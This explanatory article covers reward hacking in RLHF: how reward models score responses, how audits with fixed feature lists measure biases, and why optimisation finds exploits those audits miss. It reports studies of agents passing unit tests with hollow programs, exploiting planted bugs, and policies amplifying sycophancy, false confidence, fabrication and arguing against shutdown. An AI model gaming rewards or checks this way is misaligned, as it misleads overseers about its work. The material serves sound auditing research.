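# What a fixed list of tests can and cannot show about unknown reward hacks

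## What does an audit with a fixed list of features test?

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes the responses and can be described as a probability distribution over everything it might write for a given prompt. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

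The score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designers actually want but nobody can measure directly for millions of responses. Where the two differ, a policy can raise its score without writing anything better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as a case where the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The term is also used more loosely for any rise in proxy reward that does not raise the true reward.

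Auditors try to find the differences before a policy does. They usually use a fixed probe suite, which lists features that have distorted reward models' scores before, such as length, flattery and bold type, and has one test for each. Interpreting a clean result requires knowing where the score comes from, what a policy does with it, and what a single test measures.

### From comparisons to a score

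*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the standard recipe. Labellers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learned from all of them. Its training treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in the following form, with r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x and σ for the logistic function:

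```
P(a preferred to b | x) = exp r(x,a) / ( exp r(x,a) + exp r(x,b) )
                        = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) )
```

At a gap of zero, the labeller is equally likely to pick either response. At a gap of 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring response, and at a gap of 2, an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the comparisons.

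This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change which policy is best under the score either. A score of 4.1 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and an auditor has to compare responses to the same prompt.

The comparisons are also noisy, and few relative to the range of text the reward model has to score. The InstructGPT reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, and the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most of the compared responses came from policies that had not yet been optimised against a reward model. For text unlike those responses, the score is an extrapolation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward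 functions fit the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N, which draws N responses from a reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger N means more optimisation. The usual measure of how far this moves the output is the KL divergence, a distance between two probability distributions, given here in units called nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Much of the literature treats this upper bound as the exact value. If a model has two equally likely answers, the real divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

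Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the reference policy:

```
maximise over π:   E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )
```

The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. They also give the exact solution, in which Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

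```
π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula makes the effect of a scoring error easy to calculate. For two responses a and b to one prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the odds of a against b grow by a factor of exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β). With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 7, and a three-point advantage by about 400. The true reward does not appear in the expression, so a point given for a compliment affects the policy as much as a point given for a better argument.

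In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward, because human judgement is expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. With more optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, more optimisation brings no further gain unless the developers also collect more preference data.

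### How one probe works

A feature is a describable property of a response. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) represents each feature as a description in words paired with a classifier that detects whether any given text has the property. An exploit is a feature, or a combination of features, that the reward model rewards more than it should and that a policy can produce.

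An auditor wants to measure a feature's causal effect, which is the change in score when the feature changes and everything else stays the same. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why it is misleading to estimate this effect by comparing the average scores of responses with and without the feature. Suppose that the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos than the positive ones. The comparison then counts the penalty for typos as an effect of sentiment, and it can show a large effect even if the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment.

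Hence the counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. Auditors usually get them by asking a language model for a minimal rewrite. Wang and colleagues define the bias strength of a feature A as the average score difference over prompts x and pairs i:

```
R(A) = average over x and i of [ r(x, yᵢ with A) − r(x, yᵢ without A) ]
```

A positive R(A) means that the reward model rewards the feature, which may be appropriate. So a careful judge, either a person or a strong language model, also compares the two versions. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, with a tie counting as half. The feature is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5. An automated search for unlisted features uses the same two numbers.

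Known answers can sometimes replace the judge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics questions, where an answer can grow from about 170 words to about 480 and remain correct. An unbiased reward model should rank the concise and verbose versions above a wrong answer equally often. To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and said a competent reward model should rank the answers in this order, from best to worst: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong.

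Rewrites never change only the intended feature. A language model told to change only the sentiment, for example, will often correct the spelling too. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text twice, such as from negative to positive and back to negative, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have the corrected spelling, so its effect on the score cancels. The cancellation is exact only if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature.

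Here is an invented example. An auditor tests one reward model on five features and gets these averages:

| Feature present in the response | R(A) | J(A) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that doubles the length | −0.30 | 0.22 | Lower score, and the judge agrees |
| Flattery of the user | +0.60 | 0.18 | Bias |
| Key terms in bold | +0.45 | 0.58 | Higher score, and the judge agrees |
| Bulleted list | +0.02 | 0.49 | No clear effect |
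| Hedge in front of a wrong answer | −0.80 | 0.71 | Bias against hedging |

The last row fails the rule as written only because of how the auditor phrased the feature. If the feature were "no hedge" instead, the numbers would be +0.80 and 0.29, which is a bias that a policy could exploit by sounding certain.

Now suppose that the developers repair both faults and the auditor's second run comes back clean, but that the reward model has all along added 2.5 points to any response containing a made-up quotation from a named official. Neither run would detect this bonus, because in every pair both versions contain such a quotation or neither does, so the bonus cancels in the subtraction. Holding other features constant makes a probe accurate about its own feature, but it also prevents the probe from detecting the effects of the others. A bonus of this size is plausible. Wang and colleagues measured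 a bias strength of 2.52 for fabricated details about fictitious events in a leading open-weight reward model, while their judge preferred the fabricated version in only 16% of pairs.

### Which prompts and which responses

R(A) is an average, so it depends on the prompts and responses on which the auditor tests the reward model. These form the audit distribution. Optimisation produces a different distribution, the policy-induced distribution, which consists of incoming prompts and the optimised policy's responses to them. Lamparth and colleagues stress that the measured reliance on a feature depends jointly on the reward model, the set of features and the distribution, and that a different distribution gives a different value.

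Changing only the prompts can change an audit's result. When Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on 512 prompts of many kinds, the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, which an audit using only the broad set would have missed.

An average over prompts can hide a large gain on a few of them. If a feature gains 3 points on 5% of prompts and loses 0.1 on the rest, its average gain is about 0.06, which most auditors would call noise. But the optimal policy follows the formula above separately for each prompt, so it can use the feature on only the 5% where it gains points. Changes in the responses are harder to anticipate, because the optimised policy may not exist yet at the time of the audit. *Correlated Proxies* allows for this in its definition of a proxy, which lets proxy and true reward diverge without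 limit in places that the base policy rarely or never visits.

### Three claims that sound alike

Audit reports tend not to distinguish between the claims "this exploit is present", "this search found no exploit" and "no exploit above this size exists". These claims need very different evidence.

An audit can show that an exploit is present by finding examples of it. A single pair in which the worse response gets the higher score proves that the reward model errs somewhere. Attributing the error to a particular feature takes more pairs and a significance test, but a finite number of pairs is still enough, and only a fault in the rewrites or the judge can overturn the result. This evidence doesn't establish whether the exploit will cause damage. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn to use a bias if the text that shows it is very far from what the reference policy writes.

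A search for exploits can find none even when the reward model is terrible, because the result describes only what that search did. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful audit that applies ten kinds of perturbation, such as added quotation marks, and checks whether each one lowers the reward model's confidence in the preferred response. The reward model fails a perturbation only if the drop is statistically significant and also larger than a margin fixed in advance. Passing all ten means that the tests detected no weakness of that size, under those perturbations, on that dataset. The tests can still miss a weakness to one of the ten perturbations. For example, with 25 pairs whose score differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3, and a one-sided test at the 5% level will miss a real effect of 0.4 more than half the time.

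"No exploit above this size exists" is a claim about responses that nobody has looked at. Write t(x, y) for the true reward, on the same scale as the score, and s for the size. The claim is then:

```
for every prompt x and all responses a, b that a policy could produce:
[ r(x,a) − r(x,b) ] − [ t(x,a) − t(x,b) ]  ≤  s
```

One prompt with one pair of responses is enough to refute the claim of absence and to establish the claim of presence. Establishing the claim of absence requires showing that the inequality holds for every prompt and every pair of responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, and a language model ordinarily gives almost all of them some probability, however small. No audit can test them all, so something else has to connect the tested responses to the untested ones, such as a proven limit on how much harm a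 policy can do while it stays close to the reference policy. Such a limit need not identify any exploit. The formula also uses the true reward t(x, y), which a judge who only picks the better of two responses does not supply, so an auditor who reports a size has already assumed some way to measure true reward.

Some rewards come from programs, such as unit tests that run code or graders that check a final answer, rather than from learned models. Lamparth and colleagues state their framework for any numerical proxy that meets a regularity condition, including rewards of this sort, and the same three claims must be distinguished here too. One submission that passes every unit test by returning memorised outputs shows that an exploit is present. If the tests reject fifty known tricks, the developers have shown that their search found no exploit. This doesn't establish that no wrong program can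 pass, because the policy might write other programs and the tests try each one on only a handful of inputs.

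## What have fixed test suites caught, and what have they missed?

Fixed suites are good at finding the faults that auditors design them to find. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for biases that other researchers had reported years earlier, and all five still had significant faults involving length, hedging and agreement with the user. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two are a model from AllenAI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model.

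### Old biases in new reward models

The table gives the main results. The hedging column is in percentage points and the others are in percent.

| Reward model | Picks a concise correct answer over a wrong one | Picks a verbose correct answer over a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer opens with a hedge | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63 |
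| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 24 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 31 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance on school mathematics when the correct answer is concise, but it picks the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer is long, so most of its apparent skill is a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite fault. The accuracy of AllenAI's model, for example, falls from 81% to 56% when the correct answer gets longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias toward short ones.

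Hedging lowers an answer's score in every model. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 27% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the confident version higher in more than 99% of cases. A policy trained against this model would earn more reward by sounding certain, whether or not it was right. The size of the effect depends on the questions. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, AllenAI's model correctly scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version 63% of the time.

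To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model got right without help, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. This restriction makes the result easier to interpret, because a model that doesn't know the answer can reasonably defer to the user. Even the best of the five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time.

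Fein and colleagues also tested for two biases that they describe as new for reward models. One is a preference for certain positions in a list of options, which researchers had already found in language models. Accuracy should have stayed the same when the correct option moved between positions A, B, C and D. Instead, its standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the reward model and the questions. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first option over the last.

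The other new bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, Fein and colleagues calculated how typical each response was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated the result with the reward model's score. The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variance in the ranking of scores. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4–16% of the variance. This evidence is weaker than that for length or hedging because the test compares different responses instead of two versions of the same one, so some of the correlation could come from real differences in quality between the language models.

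Earlier findings had suggested both additions. For style, other researchers had observed that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model. Even so, answer order could have distorted reward models' scores for years without affecting any audit result, because no suite tested for it.

### Turning a list into a statistical audit

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models with their ten perturbations. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link or typing errors. The other five change the responses by swapping in synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or combining translation with length and structure.

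The audit compares the reward model's confidence in the preferred response (its Bradley–Terry probability of winning) before and after each perturbation:

```
Δᵢ = confidence before − confidence after   (for pair i)
effect size:  e = mean(Δ) / standard deviation(Δ)
p-value:      p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)
```

The p-value comes from a permutation test. If the perturbation had no effect, each Δᵢ would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the auditor flips the signs at random B times and counts how many times, c, the resulting test statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), which is 0.005 when B = 999 and c = 4. Adding one to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level.

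Running many tests also produces false alarms. Ten perturbations and 26 reward models make 260 tests, and at the 5% level about 13 would raise a false alarm even if no reward model had any weakness. The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported weaknesses to a chosen level α. For L tests, it finds the largest k such that at least k of the p-values are no greater than αk/L, and reports the tests with those k p-values as weaknesses. Zang and colleagues divide each threshold by the estimated probability that the test has nothing to find. With α = 0.05, L = 10 and k = 4, the usual threshold is 0.02, but it rises to 0.04 for a test with an estimated probability of 0.5. This makes weaknesses easier to detect in a group of perturbations that already looks harmful.

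On the chat portion of the test data, 22 of the 26 reward models showed a statistically significant loss of confidence under at least one perturbation. Synonyms and translation did the most damage, and the models had far fewer problems in mathematics and code. Some effects without a significance mark are larger than others that have one. A Gemma-based Skywork model, one of the four with no significant weakness, has effect sizes of about 0.19 under two perturbations, while another model's effect of 0.11 counts as significant. The adjusted thresholds probably explain the difference.

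Zang and colleagues also checked whether these weaknesses matter in training, which few audits do. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each one to train two policies from the same starting model, one on clean data and one with perturbed prompts and responses. They then had GPT-4o compare the two policies and told it to ignore style, format and language. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse its perturbed policy did against its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

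This is good evidence that the measurements predict something real, but it is narrower than the correlation suggests. The experiment used only ten reward models, chosen from the two extremes, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than sampling the whole range would. The training also used the same kinds of perturbation as the audit, so the experiment supports the claim that sensitivity to a listed perturbation predicts harm from that perturbation, but provides no evidence about features outside the list.

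### The case for running the same tests again

Once an auditor has built the pairs, repeating a test requires only two scores per pair and no new human labels, so developers can run the whole suite on every version of a reward model. Because the pairs stay the same, they can also compare models from different developers, as long as they use win rates or effect sizes instead of raw scores, which have no common scale.

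These comparisons are useful because reward models have different faults. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B has the smallest gap between concise and verbose answers, but Skywork-Qwen-8B is less prone to agreeing with a mistaken user. A developer training a tutoring system might reasonably choose Skywork-Qwen-8B for that reason, but a single accuracy figure would not reveal the difference.

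Repeat testing can also show that an old fault has come back. Zang and colleagues' audit includes three successive versions of Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives some of the effect sizes, where a positive number is a loss of confidence:

| Perturbation | Original | Version 0.2 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant web link | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Typing errors | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
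| Synonyms | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Translation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Extra length | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.38 |
| Markdown structure | 0.23 | 0.26 | −0.49 |

Sensitivity to web links and typing errors fell in version 0.2 and then rose again in V2. These changes are small and, without a test of the difference between versions, could be noise. The change for Markdown is much larger. V2's confidence no longer falls when the responses gain Markdown structure, so it passes that test, but it now rises by twice as much as it used to fall. The audit does not count this as a weakness because its one-sided test can only detect losses.

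Fein and colleagues caught the reversal of length bias because their test compares accuracy on concise and verbose answers and treats a gap in either direction as a fault. Developers who rerun a suite after a repair should also check for bias in both directions, since overcorrection is one of the most likely results.

### A keyword test that four reward models passed

A suite can also give a correct result that leads developers to a wrong conclusion. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies policies whose better responses also contain an unwanted feature. The title refers to a model in training that influences its own preference data, so that RLHF amplifies an unwanted behaviour.

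In one experiment, researchers trained a policy to give two kinds of response to any prompt containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. People preferred the first kind for its quality. In a survey with 20 participants and 993 usable prompts, the best response mentioned "AI" and the worst did not in 36% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.3%.

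Hahm and colleagues then tested four strong reward models, unconnected to this policy, for keyword bias. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, as similar as possible except that one frequently mentioned "AI". All four reward models usually preferred the response without the keyword, so an auditor would have recorded a pass. But when the same reward models chose among the policy's own responses by best-of-N, the share of chosen responses with the keyword rose as N increased to 16.

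The average scores explain why. Each row of this table uses a different scale:

| Reward model | "AI" version wins in matched pairs | Effect of "AI" on score in matched pairs | Score gap in the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24% | −4.5 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 14% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 13% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| QRM | 30% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

URM, for example, deducts about 1.6 points for the keyword when everything else is equal. But the policy's own responses also differ in quality, and those with the keyword score 6.5 points higher on average. If the two effects simply add, the quality difference is worth about 8 points, which outweighs the penalty.

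Even a modest share of such responses can grow quickly under selection. If a fraction p of the policy's responses contain the keyword, and these always outscore the rest, the chosen response contains it with probability:

```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

Hahm and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which the policy linked quality to the keyword on all prompts, whether or not they contained "can you". The keyword rate started at 45%. The formula predicts rates of 70%, 91% and 99% for N = 2, 4 and 8, and the measured rates were 65%, 82% and 94%. They used a reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses for this run, so the figures do not describe the four outside models.

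A keyword test would have caught the problem in the main experiment's own reward model, which had learned from the policy's responses. That model preferred the "AI" version in 77% of matched pairs, and using it for best-of-N raised the keyword rate from 0.20 to 0.60. The suite fails to warn developers only for the outside reward models, which do not favour the keyword.

To check that quality was the cause, Hahm and colleagues varied how closely it was linked to the keyword and trained a new reward model each time. The keyword rate still rose from 11% to 33% as N went from 1 to 16 when responses with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, but it did not rise when they were about equally good.

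The four outside reward models chose the better responses, and the keyword is not an exploit in the sense used here, because they under-reward it. It would therefore be unfair to say that they failed, but the test does not show that the keyword cannot spread. A few needless mentions of "AI" do little harm in a helpful answer, but other features could be more harmful. In separate experiments, with a reward model trained for each, Hahm and colleagues amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and a tendency to argue against being switched off.

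Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy, so their evidence does not show whether ordinary training produces such links. The result with slightly better responses suggests that a link need not be strong to matter.

An auditor with access to the policy can also compare the average scores of the policy's own responses with and without the feature. For the reasons given earlier, this comparison is a misleading estimate of the feature's causal effect, but it is a better guide to what best-of-N will select. The auditor still has to name the feature. Hahm and colleagues also tried a check that does not require this, which looks for prompts where the responses fall into two distinct groups with different scores. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for their policy and only 2 for an ordinary one, but more than half of the flagged prompts did not contain the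 trigger phrase.

### Detectors of known exploits in program-graded tasks

When a program assigns the reward, developers often use a detector, usually a language model that reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether the agent cheated. A good detector can recognise a familiar trick in a new task, but it may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of trick. Developers can test this directly by holding out a category, which means developing the detector without any examples of one kind of exploit and then testing it on that kind. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure related things. None was designed to hold out a category, though one of their experiments probably did so in effect.

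*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines material from eleven public datasets and sorts it into six categories, such as sycophancy, deception and tampering with the code that computes the reward. Six language models judged about 5,000 responses and agent records. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best detector reached 0.962.

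Accuracy varied widely by category. The four strongest detectors with complete results were at least 98% accurate on reward tampering, but only 54–72% accurate on exploits of the surrounding software environment, a category with at most 43 examples. They were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks with tool use than on the rest. Nobody had trained these detectors on the benchmark, but Quan and colleagues do not rule out that their original training data described all six kinds of exploit, so the categories may not have been new to them.

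Quan and colleagues also trained a small detector, leaving out one dataset at a time. Training raised its average AUROC on the left-out datasets from 0.859 to 0.895, although on one of them it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Quan and colleagues split the material by dataset and not by kind of exploit, so this mainly tests whether a detector can handle unfamiliar data. However, one run comes close to holding out a category. The evaluation's reward tampering category and the Countdown-Code dataset both have 334 examples, so leaving out that dataset appears to remove the whole category from training. The detector's AUROC on it rose from 0.969 to 0.999. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because the model was already good at recognising these exploits before training.

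In another experiment, they trained the detector on free-form responses and tested it on multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.997 on free-form responses but 0.445 on multiple choice, worse than guessing and worse than the 0.587 it scored before training. All the sycophancy examples were multiple choice, so the format and the behaviour changed together, and the result cannot show which change caused the failure. It does show that a detector can score almost perfectly on familiar material and still fail elsewhere.

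In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that work at the command line. They told agents to look for ways to pass each task's automatic checks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more intensive round, they confirmed exploits in 331 tasks and published 3,632 records of successful exploits. The most common exploit was a program that passed every check but contained no real logic.

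A language model then judged these records alongside records of honest work. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the test condition, but when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of honest records, it caught between 44% and 82% of the exploits. The study had no training stage and no held-out category. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits into eleven categories by the strategies the agents had used, so the list describes what their search found. The other 1,529 tasks are not known to be safe, since a different search might break some of them.

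Most exploits in this collection are specific to one task. A developer who fixes all 331 tasks will have better benchmarks, but a new task could have a different flaw. Records like these are useful for checking that a repair works and for training detectors, and a fixed suite has the same uses for a reward model.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the exploits themselves, in 21 text games. They added a simulated file system to the games and put four kinds of exploit in it: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a way to edit what the opponent reads. A program records each time an agent uses one, so the count doesn't depend on a fallible judge. The program can still count an innocent act as cheating, such as opening a file out of curiosity.

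Across twelve models, agents used the planted bug in 35% of the runs where it was available, and edited the opponent's text in 4%. How often a model used one kind of exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used another. For example, GPT-5.4-mini never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 40% of runs. In a separate experiment with five models, cheating generally became more common as the games became harder, so an audit that uses only easy tasks may underestimate how often models cheat.

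These rates cover only the planted exploits. Roth and colleagues assume that the original game has no bugs, so an agent that won by exploiting one would not be counted. Their environments would still suit testing detectors on held-out categories, because the designers know where each planted exploit is. A team could develop a detector on three of the four kinds and measure how often it recognises the fourth. However, a designer would have thought of that fourth kind too, and exploits that agents discover themselves may be harder to recognise.

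## Why does optimisation find exploits outside the list?

Training makes a policy produce more of whatever scores well, so a feature too rare in a sample of responses to affect an audit's results can become common if it raises the score. Lists tend to omit such features because few people have seen them.

### A feature in one response out of a thousand

Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a feature that adds 2 points to the proxy reward and subtracts 3 from the true reward, all else being equal.

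In a benchmark of randomly drawn pairs, the feature can change the ranking only if exactly one of the two responses has it, which happens in about 0.2% of pairs (2 × 0.001 × 0.999). The feature could therefore lower the reward model's measured accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The effect on an optimised policy can be far larger. By the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of the feature grow by a factor of exp(2/β), where β is the price of moving away from the reference policy:

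```
new odds  = (0.001 / 0.999) · exp(2/β)
new share = new odds / (1 + new odds)
```

| β | Growth in the odds | Share of responses with the feature | Change in average proxy reward | Change in average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.7% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 5% | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 786 times | 44% | +0.88 | −1.32 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 times | 96% | +1.91 | −2.87 |

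At β = 1 the feature is harmless in practice. At β = 0.2 it appears in almost every response, and the true reward has fallen by nearly the full 3 points while the proxy reward has risen by almost 2. Most of the change happens in a narrow range of β, and the feature appears in half of all responses at a β of about 0.29.

Making the feature rarer makes it much harder for a benchmark to sample but protects the policy only modestly. If the feature occurred in only one response per million, a benchmark would need 1,000 times as many pairs to contain the same number of examples, but the β at which the feature reaches half of all responses would only halve, to about 0.145. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the feature's rarity, while the β that makes it common falls only with the logarithm of that rarity.

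Best-of-N favours the feature less strongly in this example. With N = 16, it picks a response with the feature 1.6% of the time, and it would take N = 693 to raise that to 50%. A reward model that looks safe under best-of-16 may therefore be unsafe for reinforcement learning with a small β.

An auditor who thought to test for the feature could measure it easily. With 25 counterfactual pairs, they would find an average gap of about 2 points, several times larger than the noise in the earlier example.

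### Ten features make 1,024 combinations

A policy can also find exploits by combining features that are on the list. Ten features, each present or absent, have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If the effects also depend on the topic of the prompt, 20 topics raise the total to 20,480. Zang and colleagues' ten perturbations include only one combination.

Ten tests can miss exploits that depend on interactions between features. If every feature always added the same amount to the score, ten tests would be enough, because the auditor could predict the score of any combination by adding up the effects. But suppose a reward model adds 2 points only when a response contains a quotation, names an official and gives an exact date. If the last two features each occur independently in 10% of the audited responses, the bonus appears in only 1% of the pairs in a test of quotations. The measured average effect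 is then 0.02 points, but a policy that produces all three features gets the full 2 points.

Some reward model biases depend on the topic of the prompt. For example, one reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across prompts in general, and automated searches have found other biases confined to particular topics.

Testing every cell with 25 pairs would take 512,000 pairs. Computing a million scores may be feasible, but the auditor also needs half a million rewrites that change only the intended features, and a judge to compare the versions. An auditor could save work by testing only the 45 pairs and 120 triples of features, but would miss larger combinations. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so a list of 20 features has more than a million. A grid of any size contains only features that somebody has named.

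### What happens to qualities that the proxy leaves out

The first example simply assumed that the feature lowers the true reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect such damage. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, with these assumptions:

```
true utility   U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s
resources      C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute
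lower limits   attribute i cannot fall below bᵢ
proxy          rises with each of J attributes, J < L, and ignores the rest
```

The second line makes the attributes share resources. Once those resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. An AI system then improves the proxy as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a fixed state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the system would not yet have reached the best state for the proxy.

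Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, and that the other two start at 7. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement quality, the proxy rises steadily from 2 to about 14.1. True utility starts at 16 and rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in experiments with a gold reward model.

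True utility can rise even when a missing attribute falls to its minimum. If true utility is 3a + b, the resource limit is a + b ≤ 10 and the proxy contains only a, every unit moved from b to a adds 2 to true utility. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which harm is certain for any incomplete proxy. Going too far in any direction must make the state either impossible or undesirable, and some missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further unit of revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being does more harm. True utility can then fall below any level if the lower limit on the missing attribute is low enough.

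Text has similar trade-offs. A response has limited space, and a writer who doesn't have to be accurate can offer more striking details and express more confidence. If a reward model gives higher scores for detail and confidence but can't check facts, optimisation can raise the score by giving up accuracy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured a large bonus for fabricated details, which fits this account.

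However, the theorems do not apply directly to reward models. A reward model rarely ignores an attribute completely, and the KL penalty usually stops a policy before it reaches the maximum of the proxy. Some qualities don't compete with each other, since an answer can be both polite and correct. The argument is most convincing for qualities such as accuracy, which take a lot of effort to produce and are hard for the reward model to check.

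Adding every missing attribute to the proxy wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In its example, people value 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a + b can be at most 10. Maximising the proxy puts everything into b and produces a true value of 10, when 20 was possible. The paper proves that for any undesirable state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads to it. The proof doesn't estimate how often real training produces such a proxy. An auditor still has to check how much weight the reward model gives each attribute, as well as whether it rewards that attribute at all.

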